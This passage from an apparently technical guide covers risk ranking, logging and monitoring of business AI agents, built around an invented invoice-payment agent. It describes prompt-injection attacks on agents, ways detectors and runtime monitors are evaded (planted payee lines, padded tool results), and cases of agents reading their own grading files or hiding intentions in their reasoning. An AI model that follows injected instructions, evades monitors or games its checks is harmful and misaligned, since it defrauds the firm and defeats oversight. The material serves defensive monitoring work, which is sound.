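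The Australian Signals Directorate recommends STPA for agents too, but the method takes a lot of skilled work, and analysts may miss a technique like memory poisoning unless they also consult OWASP's list. A sensible compromise is to use the lists for every agent and STPA for the few that can do serious damage.

### What each hour of delay costs

*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that real incidents rarely depend on a single flaw, so a scenario should describe a whole path through the graph. It should also allow for delays, since a planted instruction may take effect hours or days after it arrives. The list should include problems other than attacks, such as badly chosen instructions and errors that build up over several steps, both of which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026).

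The worst scenario for the invoice agent might be that an attacker takes over a supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice with hidden instructions. The agent follows them, changes the bank details of several suppliers and keeps paying their invoices. Twenty of its payments an hour, about a quarter of the total, now go to the attacker. At €4,000 each, these payments cost the firm €80,000 an hour.

The total loss is the hourly loss multiplied by the time until someone stops the payments. That time includes the detection delay, which runs from the harmful action until a person or an automatic rule recognises it, and the time needed for containment. For simplicity, the table assumes immediate containment. It also shows the effect of a payment-system rule that caps total payments to newly changed accounts at €50,000 in any 24 hours.

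| Detection delay | Loss without the cap | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | €160,000 | At most €50,000 |
| 12 hours | €960,000 | At most €50,000 |
| 24 hours | €1.92 million | At most €50,000 |
| 10 days | €19.2 million | At most €500,000 |

The cap stops the thirteenth diverted payment, after less than 40 minutes, even if nobody has noticed the attack. It limits the loss for each day, but an undetected attack can still cost up to €50,000 every day.

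The cap works only if the agent cannot change it, so it belongs in the payment system, not in the agent's instructions. An account should also count as newly changed until a person has confirmed it. If that status expired after 30 days, an attacker could change the account details and wait 30 days. The delay to genuine payments looks modest. If five suppliers a day change banks and each is owed €4,000, their payments total €20,000 and go through without delay, while a genuine invoice for €60,000 would wait for a clerk. But the cap does not stop false invoices from a supplier whose account has not changed.

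### Ranking scenarios without likelihoods

A conventional risk register multiplies the harm of each event by its likelihood. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to classify agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For agents, likelihood is the hardest of these to estimate reliably. The Directorate and other agencies say that small changes in wording can alter the results of current security tests, and that these tests only partly reflect real use.

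Attackers also choose when and how often to try. Willison points out that vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade. If an attacker sends 20 different messages and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. In practice the attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each failure. Doshi and colleagues argue that even a low likelihood may be unacceptable where customer data or medical records are at stake.

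An estimate can also become outdated when the firm changes its software. Li and colleagues tried their attack paths on three agent frameworks and three language models. They describe the results as consistent, but only about 46% of the paths that worked succeeded on all three frameworks or all three models. A firm that replaces its model may therefore need new estimates for many of its scenarios.

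Testing for unintentional errors also has limits. If the invoice agent processes 1,000 test invoices without an error, the firm can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.3%. At 2,000 invoices a day, that could still mean about six daily errors.

For rare and deliberate events, it is better to assume that the path works and ask how much harm it could do, whether the firm could undo the harm, and how quickly it would grow. For the invoice agent, redirected payments rank first. In the extreme case, all €8 million of a day's payments could go to the thief, the firm may not recover money the thief has withdrawn, and the loss starts within minutes. A miscopied digit ranks far lower because an IBAN, the account number used across Europe, contains check digits that expose such an error.

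This approach could push far-fetched disasters to the top of the list. The graph partly prevents this, because scenarios without a path are excluded. If two scenarios are equally harmful, the firm can rank higher the one that requires an attacker to control fewer separate people or systems. Once the agent has handled enough invoices, the firm should also use the actual frequencies of common mistakes.

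### How much monitoring each tier needs

The same calculation shows how fast monitoring has to be. The process owner decides how much the firm can afford to lose in one incident, and dividing that limit by the hourly loss gives the time available to detect and stop the problem. If the limit is €100,000 and the loss is €80,000 an hour, the firm has 75 minutes, so a review every morning would be far too slow. With the cap in place, the loss takes at least a day to reach the limit, so a daily review is enough if it also happens at weekends.

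Some actions, such as sending confidential data to a stranger, do their harm before any alert can appear. Monitoring can only limit the consequences of these actions, so the firm has to prevent them. The tiers below follow from this reasoning and apply to actions rather than agents, since one agent may perform actions in several tiers.

| Tier | What puts an action there | Example | Monitoring needed |
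|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The firm can easily undo it, and losses stay small for weeks | Matching an invoice to a delivery note | Records, with a monthly review of a sample |
| Moderate | Losses take at least a day to reach the limit | Paying newly changed accounts under the cap | A review every day |
| High | Losses reach the limit within hours | Paying newly changed accounts without the cap | Automatic alerts day and night, and someone on duty who can stop the agent in time |
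| Critical | One action exceeds the limit, or nobody can undo it | Changing the account of a supplier that is owed €500,000 | A fixed rule or a person decides beforehand; monitoring checks that nothing bypasses the decision |

The cap moves the same payments from the high tier to the moderate one. It would probably also cost less than a team watching the agent overnight.

### Low-risk tasks only, or wider use under limits

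The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This would probably rule out even the capped invoice agent, because suppliers' bank details are sensitive. They reason that standards and tests are immature, so organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also recommend human approval for high-impact actions and temporary credentials for powerful permissions. Those measures would matter less if agents only did low-risk tasks, so the agencies seem to expect some organisations to go further than they advise.

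The case for wider use is that the risk of a task depends partly on the system around the agent. *KedgeFlow* (2026) describes a control layer for company agents in which the agent can only propose changes. It holds no credentials for the system it would change, and its claim that someone has approved a request does not count as approval. The design assumes that an attacker may control everything the agent proposes. In the experiments, a script played the part of the manipulated agent, so the results show whether the control layer holds, not how often a real model would fall for an attack. Whether the layer holds is the more useful thing to know for a firm that plans for the worst case.

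Such limits work only as well as the rules they enforce. *KedgeFlow* acknowledges that a permissive policy can authorise harm and that signed evidence can be wrong. The limits also fail if the agent can reach the same system another way, such as by using a password left in a configuration file. Doshi and colleagues, who favour enforceable limits, accept that some high-stakes work may call for very little autonomy or no agent at all.

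The agencies' advice seems right when an organisation cannot say what the worst outcome would be, as is probably true of most new agents with broad access. It seems too strict for a narrow task where separate software limits the loss. The invented firm could remove the agent's permission to change bank details and let it approve payments only to accounts that a person has confirmed. Clerks would then check perhaps five changes a day and leave most of the 2,000 invoices to the agent. The payment system should also refuse any payment that exceeds the purchase order, which the agent can read but not edit.

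## Recording what agents do

A clerk who reviews a sample of invoices each month and an analyst who answers an alert at night can examine only what a program recorded at the time. A firm therefore has to decide in advance which events to record and where to record them, since every possible place misses something.

### What a trace must contain

For each model call, a trace should hold the text sent, the text returned and the exact version of the model. For each tool call, it should hold the arguments (the values the agent passed to the tool, such as a new account number) and the tool's reply. It should also record events that interrupt or redirect a run, such as an error, a refused request or a clerk's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends recording changes to an agent's identity and privileges, since an investigator has to know what the agent could do at the time.

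Identifiers link these entries to one another and to records elsewhere. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney of the monitoring supplier Datadog advise keeping three identities separate: whoever started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account the receiving system recognised. For an emailed invoice, these would be the firm's invoice mailbox, the invoice agent and the agent's account in the accounting system. The firm also needs a number for the session, one for each tool call and the invoice number. Without the invoice number, an accountant with a question about one payment would have to search thousands of traces by date and amount.

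The table below shows an invented trace for the packaging supplier's invoice. Each entry would also include the invoice number, the session number and the agent's identifier and version. The table shows only one of the model calls, for brevity.

| Time | Event | Content | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | Input | Email with an invoice for €4,000 and a note of a new account ending 7731 | Message M-5520 |
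| 10:14:04 | Tool call | Read supplier record; the account on file ends 2290 | T-1 |
| 10:14:06 | Tool call | Read purchase order; 8,000 boxes for €4,000 | T-2 |
| 10:14:08 | Tool call | Read delivery note; 8,000 boxes received | T-3 |
| 10:14:10 | Model call | Everything above as input; a request to change the account as output | C-4 |
| 10:14:11 | Tool call | Change account from 2290 to 7731; accepted | T-4, accounting change A-90412 |
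| 10:14:13 | Tool call | Approve payment of €4,000; accepted | T-5, payment P-77108 |

An application log that kept only the final call would show that the invoice agent approved €4,000 for the packaging supplier at 10:14:13. The entry would be correct and look normal, but it would not show that the agent had changed the account number two seconds earlier, or that the new number came from an email. Levine and colleagues ran into this problem with Datadog's own agents. The application logs could capture an agent's last request to another system without the prompt, document or tool result that led to it.

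The full trace also helps an investigator identify the kind of harm that occurred. Hidden instructions in the email would point to an outside attack, while a clerk's request among the inputs would point to that clerk. If the agent wrote a different number from the one in the email, it probably made a copying mistake. If the number came from old correspondence that the agent had searched, the agent got it in a way nobody had approved.

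### Recording inside the agent framework

An agent framework is ready-made software that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls. It is the natural place to start recording because all the model's input and output passes through it. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes A²E, which records and scores runs in nine frameworks. For each framework, an adapter catches events such as tool calls and translates them into common types. A²E then stores each event as a span, an entry with a start time, end time, status and link to the operation that started it. These links let a reader trace a failed action back to the step that caused it.

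A record of what an agent did can reveal differences between runs that end the same way. Wang and colleagues gave one model the same programming task in two frameworks, and both runs scored zero. In the first, the agent made six tool calls to inspect files, then stopped without changing anything. In the second, it took 22 tool steps, repaired and installed the program and got the example in its instructions to work, but ran out of time before the final tests. Neither agent reported how far it had got. A firm that counted only completed cases would treat these failures as identical and miss that the second agent had nearly finished.

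The framework can also change the result. On one test of conversations with tool use, the same model succeeded in about 35% of tasks in one framework and 85% in another. A trace should therefore record the framework and its version as well as the model. A²E's tests compared frameworks on benchmark tasks and did not measure how many events the recorder missed, so they are weak evidence that such a recorder would capture every event in live business use.

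A²E's spans follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Common field names let a firm with agents from several suppliers cover them all in one search. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the conversation and for the agent's identifier, name and version. It also has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, so a firm can notice if a provider has switched versions. The firm has to add its own field for the invoice number.

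The default settings leave out the most useful evidence. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, recording software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless someone turns that on, and recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. With these defaults, the invented firm's trace would show that the agent called the tool for changing bank details at 10:14:11, but not which account it entered.

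The field names are also still changing. According to the database supplier Greptime (2026), every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the conventions for generative AI, and version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider. A detection rule that looks for the old name would stop matching, without an error message. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software supplier TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and that this repository had no official release by 21 August. A firm can still use the conventions, but it should keep to a fixed version and retest its rules after each update.

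A framework can record only the actions it handles. Developers often write tools that their own code runs directly, and OpenTelemetry advises them to add recording by hand where automatic recording misses these tools. Some actions happen before the model receives anything. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious skill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Datadog's researchers reproduced in a controlled test. Commands in the skill ran and sent a login token to the attacker while Claude Code was preparing the text for the model. The model then refused to run the skill, so someone who read only its inputs and outputs would wrongly conclude that the defence had worked.

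### Recording at the operating system

If an agent runs a script, the framework records one tool call, whatever the script does. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) records the agent from outside. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and logs the system calls made by the agent and every program it starts. System calls are the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

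The paper illustrates the difference with a skill for checking citations. An attacker has added an instruction to run a script before reporting. The agent's own log contains one command that finished without an error. The system calls show that the script opened the user's private key and connected to an outside server.

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentSpy's security rules on one example from each of five categories of attack, with 25 runs that included the malicious instruction and 25 that did not. The agent carried out the attack in 18 runs. AgentSpy detected 14 of those attacks and raised no alerts in the other 32 runs. All four misses involved the same attack, in which a script added the attacker's address to the settings of Git, a program that developers use to store and share code. The agent was allowed to edit the settings and sent no code to that address during the test, so it broke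 no rule. A changed bank account is similar, because no money is lost until the next payment.

In a second experiment, on ordinary work, the team ran 77 tasks three times each with three models and selected the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the tests. In 16 of these, two reviewers found activity unrelated to the task in at least one run, which a check of the results alone would have missed. The most common kind, in eight combinations, was contact with an outside service that the task did not call for. In six, all with the same model, the agent read the files used to grade its work.

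In 92.2% of comparisons, repeated runs of one task also resembled each other more than groups that included runs of another task. This suggests that an agent's activity may be regular enough for a baseline, but the comparison was easy because the team paired each task with the one whose skills differed most. The recording did not noticeably slow the agent, but with only ten runs in each condition, the test could have revealed only a large slowdown.

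A record at this level would add little for the invoice agent. The agent has no tool for running programs, and payments to the right and wrong accounts both appear as an encrypted connection to the accounting system. The record would be much more useful for an agent that writes and runs code. Recording at this level also requires control of the machine the agent runs on, so a customer cannot add it to an agent in a supplier's data centre. All of AgentSpy's tests used one coding agent, Codex, in a laboratory.

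### Gateways, staff computers and the business system

A gateway is a program that sits between agents and their tools and passes each request on. It can record requests from many agents in the same format, even if the agents use different frameworks, and block a request before the tool acts. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP cover both ends of a tool call and let a trace's identifier travel with the request. The tool's records can then join the agent's trace.

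A gateway doesn't record requests that bypass it. Datadog found internal applications that contacted model providers directly instead of through its gateway, and tool calls can bypass a gateway too. The invented firm could prevent this by setting the accounting system to accept the agent's requests only from the gateway. A gateway for tool calls also doesn't record the email that led to a request, unless the model traffic passes through it as well. Attackers can also target the gateway itself. Levine and colleagues mention that attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and model providers, in March 2026.

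Security software on staff computers can record agents that the firm's servers never detect. Scalzi describes two preview settings in Microsoft Defender. AiAgentProtection collects data through hooks, which are connection points that an agent's maker provides for other software. AiAgentNetworkInspection examines the network requests of agents without hooks. Both settings can audit or block, and both require a beta version of Defender. The standard policy for managed computers turns on only AiAgentProtection, so administrators have to turn on network inspection with a script. The hooks exist only for four coding agents, so if a clerk installed an assistant to fill in forms, Defender could record at most its network traffic.

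Defender also covers some cloud agents, such as those built in Copilot Studio and Microsoft Foundry. It can cover other companies' agents if developers build them with Microsoft's Agent 365 software kit. For Copilot Studio agents, it inspects each tool call before the agent runs it, but its default rules only audit. Administrators have to turn on the collection of prompt text separately, so a security team that only switches on Defender could receive an alert without the prompt text that triggered it.

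Analysts can search the resulting records in Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM. Some of the log tables for agents exist by default, while administrators have to set up others. Microsoft 365 Copilot's activity, which Defender does not monitor, reaches Sentinel through its own connector and appears in the CopilotActivity table. A rule that searches only the tables for other agents would miss it.

The business system has the most reliable record of what changed. The invented firm's accounting log records the old account number, the new one, the time and the login that made the change. It would record these even if an attacker had stolen the agent's password and bypassed the framework and gateway. It doesn't record the reason, so the framework should pass the tool call's number with each change. If the accounting software has no field for this number, a free-text comment field will do.

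| Place of recording | Records well | Cannot see | Value for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Inputs, model calls, tool calls and their order | What happens inside a script or tool; actions outside the framework | Essential, with content turned on |
| Gateway | Requests from many agents in one format | Requests that go around it; usually the reason for a request | Useful once several agents share tools |
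| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections | The meaning of a business action; agents on suppliers' machines | Low |
| Staff computers | Supported coding agents | Most other agents; agents on servers | None, as the agent runs on a server |
| Business system | The change itself, however it came about | Why the agent made it | Essential |

### Keeping agents away from their own records

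The insider in the Five Eyes example could get the update agent to delete the firewall logs because the agent had write access across the file system. Telling the agent to leave the logs alone would be a weak defence, since the insider attacks by giving it different instructions.

It is better to make the deletion ineffective by having each firewall immediately send a copy of every log entry to a separate store. A collection program adds the entries using its own account, and the agent's account has no access to the store. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolated zones where agents have no write access to logs, and human approval before any logs are deleted. With these measures, the update agent could still erase the firewall's copy, but the analysts would have their own, probably including an entry for the deletion.

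An agent that controls its own machine might stop the collection program or prevent entries from leaving. To reveal gaps, the program can number its entries, and the log store can raise an alert when entries stop arriving from a normally busy agent. A hash chain makes changes to stored entries detectable. Each entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so if someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next one. Someone with full control of the store could recalculate the whole chain, so the firm should regularly save the latest fingerprint outside the store.

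None of this helps if an entry was false or missing from the start. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. The invented firm could compare the account changes in its accounting log with those in its traces every night. If the log contains six changes by the invoice agent and the traces contain five, the framework did not record one change made through the agent's account.

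The same care should apply to the people and programs that read the traces. A²E's display, for instance, can query the database but cannot change its contents. Analysts need only read access, and a language model that reviews traces should not be able to edit them either.

### Confidential information in traces

A full trace copies bank details, staff names and whatever else an email contains into a second database, where they may be easier to steal than from the original systems. Datadog's teams found email addresses and other personal details in the inputs and outputs of their own agents. This is one reason OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default.

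Leaving the content out permanently would make the invoice trace nearly useless. OpenTelemetry recommends that live systems with large or sensitive records keep the content in a separate store and put only a reference to it in the trace. The store can then have stricter access rules. At the invented firm, an analyst could see the order of the tool calls immediately but open the email only for a case under investigation, with a record of who opened it. Access also has to work outside office hours so that the content is available in an emergency.

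Passwords and keys never need to be in a trace. If an agent has to pass a key to a tool, the record can name the key instead of containing it. Account numbers are harder because the number is the evidence. The firm could store the last four digits and a fingerprint of the full number, calculated with a secret key. The same account always produces the same fingerprint, so an investigator could find every supplier record that contains the attacker's account without seeing anyone's full number. If the calculation didn't use a secret key, a thief could compute fingerprints for likely account numbers until one matched. Legal retention periods also affect how long the firm must keep these records.

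### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out some reasoning before they act. This reasoning is also text generated by the model and may leave out whatever determined the result, so an investigator can't assume it explains the action. A model that has followed a hidden instruction in an invoice might write only that the supplier has changed banks. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that some AI systems have given false information or concealed their intentions. Bühler and colleagues point out that some providers return the reasoning in encrypted form, so investigators can't always read it.

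The reasoning can still be a useful lead. When AgentSpy's records left an agent's purpose unclear, the reviewers turned to the agent's log of reasoning and actions. In the task on fabricated citations, the agent reached the right answer by a poor method. The log helped the reviewers notice that it had looked up publications by title instead of checking each one's permanent identifier, as instructed.

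Companies can also monitor an agent's reasoning for unsafe plans before it acts, a use that Srikumar and Nguyen mention and the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* recommends. A plan to redirect payments would justify an alert, but the absence of such a plan from the reasoning would be much weaker evidence that the agent is safe.

The best way to investigate is probably to compare the agent's reasoning with the recorded events. Suppose the invoice agent writes that it has confirmed the new account with the supplier. The agent has no tool for contacting suppliers, so the statement must be false or repeat a claim from the email. Either way, the firm should stop the payment. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatic checks for mismatches between what an agent says and does.

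### Whether full logging costs too much

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that full logging becomes impractical. In their example, a bank uses agents to check new clients, and recording every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents costs too much to store and process. They also point out that different companies hold the data. Storage is the easiest of these problems to test with figures.

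Storing the agent's records is affordable for a process that pays out €8 million a day. If each invoice produces 250 KB of records, roughly 40,000 words of text, an agent handling 2,000 invoices a day produces 500 MB a day, or about 183 GB a year. A thousand such agents would produce about 183 TB a year. At an assumed price of €25 per terabyte a month, keeping a year of records costs less than €5 a month for one agent and about €4,600 a month for a thousand.

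Loading everything into a SIEM would cost more, because such products make the data searchable and often charge by volume. At an assumed €2 per gigabyte, loading one agent's records would cost about €370 a year, and loading a thousand agents' records would cost about €365,000. The firm can reduce the cost by sending only the tool calls and identifiers to the SIEM and keeping the long texts in cheap storage.

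Much of the volume is also repetition. Each model call includes the agent's standing instructions and everything that has happened so far, so a simple recorder stores the same text repeatedly. Levine and colleagues cite Datadog's finding that standing instructions made up 69% of the text sent to models in the traces it analysed. If the same share applied to the invoice agent's 250 KB, storing each version of the instructions only once would reduce a case to about 78 KB. But the text per request more than doubled in a year for Datadog's median customer, so a firm's volume may also grow.

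Reading the records costs far more than storing them. If people spent five minutes on each invoice trace, reading them all would take 167 hours a day. A language model could read them instead. Providers charge for text by the token, which is about four characters, so a 250 KB trace is about 62,500 tokens and a day's traces come to 125 million. At an assumed €1 per million tokens, that is €125 a day, or about €46,000 a year for one agent, compared with about €55 a year for storage.

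But the firm does not have to read everything with the same care. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how Anthropic reduced the extra computation required by its filters for policy violations from 23% to about 1%. A light check scans all the traffic, and a more intensive analysis covers only the small share it flags. The invoice firm could likewise examine every change of bank details closely and check routine matches with a simple rule.

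Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies not to capture every reasoning step and tool call. They compare this with network monitoring, where engineers may log one packet in a thousand. Sampling works well for measuring traffic but is poorly suited to investigating a single payment. If the invoice agent kept one trace in a thousand, it would keep two a day, and the trace of a fraudulent change would almost certainly be missing. A sample may be enough for an agent that summarises meeting notes, but if an agent moves money, the firm should record every case and limit the analysis instead.

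The remaining cost is joining records from different companies, which cheaper storage does not reduce. The model provider may hold details of model calls, the email provider holds the message, the accounting supplier holds the change, and the bank holds the payment. They may each use their own identifiers and delete records on their own schedules. Before signing a contract, the firm should therefore ask whether the supplier stores the customer's trace number, how quickly it can export its records and how long it keeps them.

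If a supplier does not store the trace number, an investigator has to match records by time and amount. The invoice agent starts a new case every 43 seconds on average, so if the accounting supplier's clock is two minutes off, several invoices could fit the same entry. Two invoices for exactly €4,000 might then be impossible to tell apart.

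## Detecting unusual or forbidden actions with rules and baselines

Monitoring software can search an agent's records with rules or with baselines. A rule describes an event the organisation always wants to know about, such as a payment to an unconfirmed account. A baseline describes the agent's normal activity, so that the software can raise an alert when the agent departs from it. Baselines can catch problems that nobody thought to write a rule for, but most unusual activity in a business process is harmless.

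### Rules for single actions and for sequences

The simplest rules check one tool call at a time. For the invoice agent, the firm might want an alert for any payment above the amount on the purchase order, any call to a tool missing from the agent's inventory entry, and any change of bank details while no clerk is signed in. Such rules need little computing power, and an analyst can see at once why an alert appeared.

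They are less useful when each step is permitted and only the combination is harmful. A sequence rule could raise an alert whenever the agent changes a supplier's account and pays that supplier within a day. In the packaging supplier's case, the alert would appear two seconds after the change. If five suppliers a day legitimately change banks, the rule would raise up to five false alerts a day, which a clerk can handle.

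The rule has to group events by supplier. Each invoice is a separate run, so an attacker could send one invoice to change the account and another an hour later to collect the money. A rule that searched one trace at a time would miss the connection. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes detection programs that count events for each person, device or task, such as five refused access requests in ten minutes. Its baseline program connects events over time for one such entity, but not across entities. If such a program tracked events only by agent, it would miss a fraud in which one agent changed the account and another made the payment.

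The time limit is also a weakness. Many suppliers give customers 30 days to pay, so the first payment to a false account may come weeks after the change. As with the payment cap, the rule should apply until a person has confirmed the account.

### Checking stated properties against a live trace

Runtime verification is a more formal way to do this. Someone writes a property that every run must satisfy, and a program called a monitor reads the run's events one by one and reports any that break that property. The monitor checks only what the agent does in that run, so it doesn't have to predict what the language model might do.

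For the invoice agent, the property could be:

pay(s, a) → once confirmed(s, a)

In words, the agent may pay supplier s at account a only if a person has already confirmed that account for that supplier. The monitor keeps a list of confirmed pairs. At 10:14:11 the agent changes the packaging supplier's account to the one ending in 7731, which doesn't break the rule. At 10:14:13 it asks to pay that account. The monitor doesn't find that supplier and account paired in its list, so it reports a violation. With "once[0, 24 h]", the rule would accept only a confirmation from the last 24 hours.

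This notation is a simplified form of metric first-order temporal logic. "Metric" means that a rule can specify lengths of time, and "first-order" means that it can refer to a particular supplier and account, so a confirmation for one supplier does not satisfy the rule for a payment to another.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and banking tasks with prompt-injection attacks. It started with five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting something or sending money. On runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of the attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs.

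Those rules did badly because the recorded runs contain no approvals. The monitor therefore flagged every risky action, regardless of what came before it. The paper acknowledges that a list of forbidden words would have given the same results.

A rule that used the account history did better, flagging a payment only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data the agent had read earlier. Compared with flagging every unapproved payment, this cut false alerts in the banking tasks from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70%. The false-alert rates come from only 25 harmless runs. Across 700 such runs by many models, however, the narrower rule removed 75 false alerts, and it could not add any because it flags only a subset of the unapproved payments.

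The history can also be false. Kekatos and colleagues planted a line containing the attacker's account number, formatted like account data, in the text the agent had read. The attacker then counted as a known payee, and the rule stopped flagging 94% of the 403 attacks it had caught. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if the name appeared in the reply to a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines worked after that, and detection did not fall. The stricter rule would still fail if an attacker controlled the system that answers the lookup. The invented firm should therefore keep its list of confirmed accounts where clerks can edit it but the agent cannot.

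An alert's usefulness also depends on when it comes. With the five general rules, the first alert came before the final harmful tool call in 52.4% of the successful attacks and only at that call in another 17.7%. To stop an attack when the first alert comes at the final call, the monitor has to check the call before the tool runs it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that does this and proves that if a trace has obeyed the rules so far, it will still obey them after the next call. If the model cannot produce an acceptable call within a set number of attempts, the system returns an error. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses the same language to check live runs and finished traces. A firm with such a tool could test a new rule on last month's invoices before using it to block calls.

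The proof covers only the rules people have written, and some harms are hard to express as rules. Kekatos and colleagues also ran their general rules on 571 records from R-Judge, where most of the unsafe behaviour is in the text, such as bad advice or a breach of privacy. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, barely better than chance. Detecting harm in such text requires a monitor that interprets meaning.

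### Baselines and the deviation score

Attackers can phrase an injected instruction in endless ways. In *Exabeam*, a 2025 Computer Weekly interview, Steve Wilson of the security supplier Exabeam points out that people have written prompt injections in emojis and hidden them in images and videos. He argues for tracking how agents behave instead. Exabeam sells behaviour analytics, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound because a hijacked agent has to act to cause harm, however the instruction arrives.

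The first step is to choose features, the quantities that the software will measure. Suppose the invented firm has a second agent, which answers suppliers' questions about payments. It normally reads 40 supplier records an hour, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation measures how widely the hourly figures spread around their mean. One day the agent reads 90 records in an hour. The deviation score, also called a z-score, is:

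z = (x − mean) / standard deviation = (90 − 40) / 10 = 5

Hourly counts of business activity rarely follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, because work arrives in bursts. If they did, a score of 5 or more would occur by chance in about one hour in 3.5 million. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, the only guarantee is that such a score occurs in at most one hour in 26, or about 28 hours a month. It is safer to count how often the agent's own past hours reached a given score than to calculate the probability from a formula.

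The most likely explanation for the 90 records may be a busy hour. Suppose the agent usually answers 20 questions an hour and reads two records for each. If 45 suppliers write in after the firm sends out payment statements, the agent would be expected to read 90 records. Records per question would still be two, so the deviation score for this second feature would be zero. The feature also helps detect unusual behavior that the hourly total misses. An agent that answers ten questions and reads 40 records has an ordinary total but has read twice the usual number per question.

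No count of this kind would reveal the fraud against the packaging supplier. If an average of five suppliers a day change banks independently, the standard deviation is about 2.2, so one fraudulent change above that average gives a score of only 0.45. Baselines are much better at detecting harm that requires a lot of activity, such as copying the whole supplier file, than harm that takes a single call.

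A feature is also risky if attackers can set its value. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent runs. The detectors had learned that runs with short tool results were more likely to be attacks. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the text that carried the injected instruction, one detector's success rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and another's from 68.2% to zero. They did not check whether the longer instructions would still fool an agent, but an attacker who writes a web page or an email can easily make it longer.

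Some events have no meaningful average, such as the first time an agent uses a tool or contacts an address. Software can raise an alert the first time such an event occurs. The programs in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* flag the first appearance of a pair, such as a person and a device, and use deviation scores for volumes.

Most systems then combine several scores, since one unusual figure is weak evidence. A common method is to add the scores and divide the total by the square root of the number of scores. Three scores of 2 give 6 / √3, or about 3.5, which is much rarer than a single score of 2. The formula assumes the scores vary independently. If a busy day raises all three together, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the combined score should stay at 2. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) compares its combined score with a lower threshold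 for early warnings and a higher one for confirmed alerts. It also compares each user with colleagues in similar roles, so a rush that affects the whole department doesn't make each member look suspicious.

### Salesforce's system for 12,000 agents

At the [un]prompted security conference in March 2026, Salesforce security data scientists Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang described a baseline system for agents on a much larger scale (Handelman, in *[un]prompted 2026*). The details below are second-hand, from *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a third party's notes on a transcript of the talk. A shorter summary with the same title repeats the main figures.

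The system monitors Agentforce, the platform on which Salesforce and its customers build agents. On a typical day it covers 55,000 customer organisations, more than 12,000 active agents and about 1.8 million prompts, and it raises fewer than 30 alerts that need investigation. Each customer designs its own agents, so Salesforce cannot write one set of rules for all of them. Salesforce is also not allowed to read customers' prompts. The system therefore works from records of what the agents did, such as which tools they called and which data they read.

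Each session gets three scores, which measure how many standard deviations it is from the baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation. The priority of an alert depends on all three. A user who asks for far more data than usual may just have a deadline, but the session is more suspicious if the agent has never behaved this way for any user. According to the notes, baselines for agents produced substantially fewer false alerts than baselines for users alone, because an agent's work is more constrained than a person's. This is plausible, but the notes give no figures.

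The useful features were simple. They included the number of database calls in a session, the proportion of the available data that the agent accessed, how rarely agents read the columns it accessed, and whether those columns held personal data. The team had expected attackers to write complicated database queries, so it built a calculator to score complexity. This failed because the agents write the queries themselves, and a high score mostly reflected how a customer had designed the agent. The team also dropped features that required combining several large tables. Using a single table cut the model's retraining time to a third.

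An earlier problem was that the logs recorded each event but not the user or agent that caused it. The team needed both names to tell a heavy user from a hijacked agent. Salesforce also chose a simple distance measure over a more complex and possibly more accurate algorithm, so that a language model could explain each alert to the customer in plain English.

Alerts on a new agent are unreliable for roughly the first 14 days, while the system learns what is normal. After that, alerts appear 12 to 24 hours after the activity, because the software builds baselines overnight and scores sessions in batches. In the invented firm's worst scenario, the firm would lose up to €1.92 million during that delay without the payment cap. The notes describe the pipeline as a pilot. Salesforce plans to score sessions while they run and, after tests with simulated attacks, to shut some of them down automatically.

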